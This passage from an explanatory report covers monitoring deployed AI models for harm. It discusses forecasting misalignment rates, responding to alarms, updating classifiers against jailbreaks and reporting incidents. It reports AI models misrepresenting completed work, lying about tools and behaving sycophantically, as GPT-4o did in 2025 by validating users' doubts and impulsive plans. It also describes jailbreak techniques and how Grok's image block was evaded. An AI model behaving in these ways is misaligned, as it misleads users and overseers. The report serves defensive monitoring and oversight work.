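The study also shows why careful records matter. Williams and colleagues filed an earlier version before the release, then improved the simulation and registered their forecasts the day before they saw any real outcomes. They later found that they had registered the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. They also corrected an error in the forecasts from the conventional test. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. Correcting them raised the p-value for the simulation against the assumption of no change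 from 0.20 to 0.66, and against the conventional test from 0.006 to 0.047. They published all versions, so outsiders can see the difference.

### Using the forecasts

A forecast is useful for monitoring only if the team knows how much the actual rate can differ from it before something is wrong. With a median error of 1.5-fold, half of forecasts miss by more than that, so a company that investigated every such miss would investigate about ten out of 20 categories after each release. Allowing a fivefold difference in either direction would cause few false alarms, but a harm could triple without prompting an investigation. Forecasts are therefore best for catching large surprises in the first days after a release, until the company has enough real data for a new baseline.

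The company can narrow the range by also replaying the same conversations with the old model. Suppose the old model produces 20 harmful replies per 100,000 in the simulation and the new one produces 30. Both rates may be too low, but the ratio of 1.5 should be more reliable than either rate. If the old model's real rate is 40, the company should expect about 60 from the new one. If it then observes 80, the new model's replies to familiar conversations explain only half the rise, and the team should look for changes in what users ask or in how the tools behave. This method uses the same kind of overlap as with two graders, and it fails in the same way if the simulation distorts one model's behaviour more than the other's.

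Tools are the most likely source of such distortion, because a replayed model may receive different search results or find different files. Williams and colleagues tested a remedy by having a language model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model then tried to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. At first the simulation fooled it only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly what guessing would produce. Smaller companies may struggle to copy this method, since few store complete snapshots of the files their models worked on.

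### How well public data serve outsiders

Researchers without access to a company's private conversations can replay public ones instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, using WildChat, a set of public conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, graded the replies in 19 categories, and compared each category's rate with its rate in real ChatGPT traffic.

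The public data gave a rough idea of which failures are common and which are rare. About 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so a prediction of 10 cases per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about one to 110. The typical error was much smaller, averaging 2.44-fold with the public WildChat data and 1.75-fold with recent private data for the three models that Williams and colleagues examined.

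Comparing models is harder. When Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to pick which of two models had the lower real rate in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they ranked all five models within each category, the average rank correlation with the real order was 0.57. An outsider who used WildChat to claim that a new release was safer in a particular category would be wrong about a third of the time.

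The predictions were worst for six categories of failure that involve tools or long tasks, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these categories than for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight kinds of misaligned action, which include these six, but the two figures probably use different averages. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting, so they contain few situations in which such failures could occur.

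Outsiders also usually can't read a model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned actions only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but made predictions about concealed uncertainty roughly three times worse. Not seeing the reasoning is therefore less of an obstacle than the age and simplicity of the conversations.

Because WildChat never changes, anyone can use it as a fixed test set for any company's models. Sheahan and Carroll tried this with 15 models from four companies and 10,000 prompts. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated safety test, the two rankings were nearly identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). But both rankings may simply reflect the general quality of the models, and the grader was an OpenAI model, which could favour other OpenAI models. The comparison with private traffic covers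 only OpenAI's models, so nobody outside the other companies knows how well WildChat predicts their real rates.

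## Acting on a signal and reporting it

Suppose the CUSUM at the hypothetical service raises an alarm. Harmful outputs in the daily sample of 20,000 conversations seem to have risen from 20 to about 30, which would mean 700 extra harmful outputs a day across the service, or about 29 an hour. The team needs to act quickly, but if it tightens a filter before finding out what changed, it could block thousands of harmless users when the alarm was caused by a logging fault.

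### From the alarm to the fix

The team should first confirm that the log and the safeguards work. It can compare the number of logged conversations with billing records, check what share of them have a classifier score, and look for version changes in the past week. It should also send a few known violating prompts every hour by the same route as customers' requests, and check that each one produces a block and a log entry. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. A chart of flags from those chats would have stayed at zero, just as it would if the classifiers had been running and found no violations.

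The team should then have people label a fresh sample, because the conversations that set off an alarm are often unusually bad by chance, which exaggerates the rise. In 40,000 new conversations, the team would expect to find about 40 harmful outputs if nothing has changed and about 60 if the rise is real. If it treats 50 or more as confirmation, it will confirm a real rise 92% of the time and a false alarm 7% of the time. For a harm such as help with a weapon, the team should act without waiting for this sample.

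The team can also use the labelled cases to judge severity and spread. One correct set of instructions for a nerve agent is more urgent than 60 insults from 55 accounts, which can wait until after the weekend. To measure spread, the team should count the accounts, products and languages affected, since a problem confined to one product may need only a local fix.

Containment limits the harm while the team looks for the cause. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists several options for AI providers, including revoking access, isolating the servers that run a model, restricting what agents can do and returning to an earlier version known to be safe. Revoking access suits cases where a few persistent accounts are behind the rise. A rollback affects every user and undoes the new release's improvements, but it is often the quickest remedy when the rise began with that release,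 provided the company has kept the old version ready to run.

After the fix, the team must check both harmful outputs and false positives. Suppose a stricter classifier brings harmful outputs in the sample back to 20 a day, but wrongful blocks across the service rise from about 1,430 a day to 5,000. The company then blocks about five extra harmless conversations for each harmful output it prevents. That may be acceptable if the outputs are dangerous medical advice, but hardly if they are insults.

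Harmful outputs can also fall because people lost interest in a jailbreak. To check, the team can keep the old classifier running in shadow mode. If the new classifier stops many violating requests that the old one would have let through, people are still trying the jailbreak and the fix is working.

### What each signal suggests

The first response depends on which signals moved together. The causes below are the most likely, but the team still has to confirm them by reading conversations.

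| What changed | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success rate only | New technique, weaker safeguard or better detector | Rerun the fixed test set, and run the detector on older traffic |
| Repeated blocks only | Campaign, a few persistent users or a harmless trend | Count accounts and label 50 blocks |
| New unsafe cluster only | Unlisted misuse or a fault in the model | Read the conversations and compare model versions |
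| False positives in one group only | Classifier error or a new harmless use | Restore the old threshold for that group if the risk is low |
| Success rate and repeated blocks both rise | A published jailbreak that sometimes works | Search answered traffic for the template and block it |
| Success rate rises, repeated blocks fall | Attackers have found a version that works | Read what the previously blocked accounts now receive |
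| Success rate and false positives both rise | A classifier that no longer suits the model or traffic | Recalibrate it or restore the previous version |
| Repeated blocks and false positives both rise | A filter that has become too strict | Undo the latest filter change |
| New cluster and success rate both rise | A jailbreak serving an unlisted purpose | Contain the jailbreak, then define the new harm |
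| All four jump on one day | A change in logging, grader or version | Check the records before touching any safeguard |

### Measuring the response

Three durations show how quickly a company responded:

- **Time to detect** runs from the start of the rise until staff confirm it.
- **Time to contain** runs from that confirmation until the harmful rate returns to its baseline.
- **Time to notify** runs from the confirmation until a report reaches the authorities or the people affected.

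Suppose the rise began on Sunday morning, staff confirmed it on Thursday morning, and the rate was back to normal on Friday morning. The company took four days to detect the problem and one to contain it, and about 3,500 extra harmful outputs reached users. If it had counted the problem as contained when it deployed the fix, it could have recorded a short containment time even if the fix did nothing.

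An average time to detect leaves out incidents that nobody has found, so it can rise when monitoring improves. If ten incidents took three days each to detect and a new detector then finds one that had been running for 90 days, the average rises from three days to about eleven.

Detection can take much longer than containment. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar criticises Anthropic over incidents that occurred during evaluations of its models rather than in customer traffic. The earliest occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

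### Updating a safeguard from one example

A team that has found a new jailbreak may have only a few examples to train a classifier on. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) showed that one example can be enough. The paper's best method had four steps.

1. The team supplies one successful example of each jailbreak technique.
2. A language model writes up to 1,000 imitations of each technique, aimed at different harmful requests.
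3. The team trains its input classifier on the examples, the imitations and harmless prompts.
4. It sets the threshold so that the system refuses as many prompts as before.

Peng and colleagues tested this on six techniques and three language models. The success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks using the same techniques and by 93.6% for altered versions, such as a request in Morse code instead of a simple letter cipher. The average success rate after training was about 1.3% with the imitations and 12% without them.

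Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but the prompts used for training and for this test both came from WildChat, which probably makes the result look better than it would on other prompts. The method also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues caution that rapid response may not be enough when a single harmful answer can cause great damage.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) later automated more of the process in *AdaptiveGuard*, building a small classifier that detects unfamiliar prompts and updates itself on them. It reached its best defence against a new attack after a median of two training steps, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at about 85% on familiar prompts. The speed was measured in training steps, not hours, so the result doesn't show how long a company would need to respond.

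*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports how long it takes to update the classifier in a commercial product made by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing at least 30 examples. Language models then write and check about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless, and the system retrains the classifier. The whole update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did it by hand. At 29 extra harmful outputs an hour, finishing 24 hours sooner would prevent about 700.

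The table shows how the original classifier and the updated ones performed on two of the new threats.

| Threat | Recall before | Recall after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreaks using role-play | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The original classifier caught nearly all the role-play jailbreaks, but it also blocked two-thirds of the harmless role-play in the test. A team that measured only missed attacks would not have noticed this overblocking. The update worked partly because its training data included harmless conversations that closely resembled harmful ones.

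From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data. Staff still confirm every threat, partly to prevent attackers from feeding the system misleading examples. The system handles only single exchanges, and the update time excludes the time needed to discover the threat. Its automatic search for new harms waits until a cluster has 30 conversations, which would take almost two months for a harm seen four times a week. Sangfor employees co-wrote the paper.

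Such systems also depend on detecting new kinds of prompts. In Sangfor's tests, AdaptiveGuard never adapted to two new kinds of misinformation because the prompts looked ordinary. This comparison comes from a competitor, but the weakness is plausible in any detector that flags unusual prompts.

### What companies promise

The large developers describe response procedures but do not set fixed response times. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident plan covering detection, triage, investigation and mitigation. It commits OpenAI to report incidents to authorities "within the required deadlines" but sets no deadline for containing them. A separate document, the Preparedness Framework, sets out OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it and adding stronger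 monitoring during development.

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 also sets no deadline for responding to a jailbreak. The timing depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, what resources a response needs and how the response would affect legitimate users. The company pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and hires firms to search criminal forums for others.

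*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave NVIDIA's incident procedures a score of 75%. The passages it quotes from NVIDIA's framework cover rollbacks, reduced access and regular drills, but not time limits. Flexible deadlines are reasonable because jailbreaks differ so much in severity, but a company could set a deadline for each level of severity, such as four hours to contain a jailbreak that gives serious help with a weapon. It could also publish how often it meets these deadlines.

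According to Anthropic's Risk Report, the company had planned in 2025 to use offline monitoring to find jailbreaks in real use and measure how often people discovered them. By February 2026 it had given this less priority because the results weren't "actionable enough to prioritize". This concerned chemical and biological weapons, where successful attacks are so rare that a trend is hard to measure. Anthropic still lists offline monitoring among the safeguards on Fable 5, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending it to most internal use of its most advanced agents.

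### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of a harmful update. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic (too ready to agree with users) and sometimes validated users' doubts or encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff could see the problem in early use and user feedback. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce it, and on Monday they began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

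OpenAI therefore took about three days from the start of the release to recognise the problem and roughly two more to remove the update. That is fairly quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so many people could have used the faulty version. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints before the rollback.

OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests was specifically for sycophancy. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. Users can rate agreeable answers more highly, so their ratings were a poor way to find out whether the model had become too agreeable.

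In hindsight, the problem would probably have shown up earlier in the share of replies that endorse a false belief or reckless plan. OpenAI could have given the old and new models the same 500 messages from users who were deluded, angry or about to make a bad decision, and used a grader to count the endorsements. If the old model had endorsed the user's belief or plan in 25 replies and the new one in 75, the difference would have been far too large to be chance. The same grader could have checked replies from the small trial. Jailbreak success and block rates would probably have stayed flat, since users were not attacking the model and its replies would not necessarily have triggered a filter.

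However, a company can't have a dedicated test for every fault in advance. Here, the testers' unease was the earliest warning, and it could have prompted someone to write one. OpenAI has since committed to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good.

### Grok's sexualised images in January 2026

On 9 January 2026, xAI restricted image generation with its chatbot Grok on the social network X to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, reports that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images of real women and children every hour.

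Five days later, on 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos to put real people in revealing clothes. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to paying subscribers too. DW reports that X also restricted some image generation by location. But the next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports suggesting that the block on editing was not yet working. TechSpot reported that it was easy to get round.

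The hourly share of edited photographs in which a real person wears less than in the original would probably have been the best early sign of the surge. Suppose Grok made 300,000 images an hour, and 3,000 were sexualised images of real people. A random sample of 1,000 images would contain about ten, so graders could have noticed within an hour. Grouping similar requests from different accounts would also have shown the pattern. A block rate would have missed these images because they got through, and a jailbreak rate would have missed those from users who simply asked.

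A surge this large and public may not have been hard to detect. xAI may have been slow to decide to stop it, but its announcements don't show when its staff first knew. The restriction to subscribers was also weak containment, because it could reduce the number of users but not the number of images each remaining user could make. After the second announcement, automated tests from several countries and account types would have shown xAI within minutes whether the block worked.

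### What companies must report to authorities

The main laws on advanced AI models require reports of particular incidents, most of which involve serious harm, so a rise in any of the four signals does not normally have to be reported by itself.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | What to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties have applied since August 2025; signing the code is voluntary | Serious incidents involving the model | Under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or certain violations of fundamental rights |
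| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or loss of control that causes injury or death | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |

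Developers that don't sign the European code must still report serious incidents without undue delay under the Act itself. New York has already amended its law, and any of these rules could change, so a company should check the current texts before copying the deadlines into its response plan.

The deadlines start at different moments. Under the European code, the deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident. The log should therefore record when the alarm went off, when staff confirmed it and when they learned of any real-world harm. Without those times, a company could miss a deadline or be unable to show that it met one.

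The laws also cover different harms. Images like Grok's could count as a serious incident in Europe if they violated fundamental rights and the model fell under the rules. They would probably not meet California's definition, which focuses on physical injury and catastrophes. Wrongly blocking thousands of pharmacists would probably not require a report under any of the three laws.

### Whether to publish the figures

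Most developers publish selected cases and test results instead of rates at regular intervals. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, for example, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Such cases help other companies recognise an attack, but outsiders need regular figures to see a trend. Publishing regular figures would also make it harder for a company to report only its good months.

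The privacy objection to publishing these figures is the easiest to answer. A rate for the whole service reveals nothing about any one user. A count of three cases in a language with few users might, so the company can combine small groups or publish only an upper limit on the count.

A more serious concern is that published figures could help attackers. If a live dashboard showed blocks by type of jailbreak, attackers could try a new one and see whether the company noticed. Quarterly figures for broad categories would give them much less information. The company can withhold its thresholds, its detection rules and the names of subjects where its safeguards are weak. Anthropic already removes some details from its Risk Reports for public safety.

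The strongest objection is that outsiders can't verify the figures, which depend on definitions, graders and samples the company chooses. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes Anthropic's Risk Reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request an outside review of the reports and approve the company's choice of reviewer. An outside review is better than none, but how much it can establish depends on the reviewer's access to data. The statistician who reviewed YouTube's violation rate, for example, could check the method but not the underlying numbers.

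A reviewer could test a monitoring system without reading private conversations. The reviewer would send it 200 violating conversations from ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the company in advance which accounts they were, and then ask which conversations it flagged. If it flagged 180, its recall on those attacks would be about 90%, give or take four percentage points. The reviewer would also need trusted staff to relabel a random sample of real flags, since a system that flagged everything would catch all 200.
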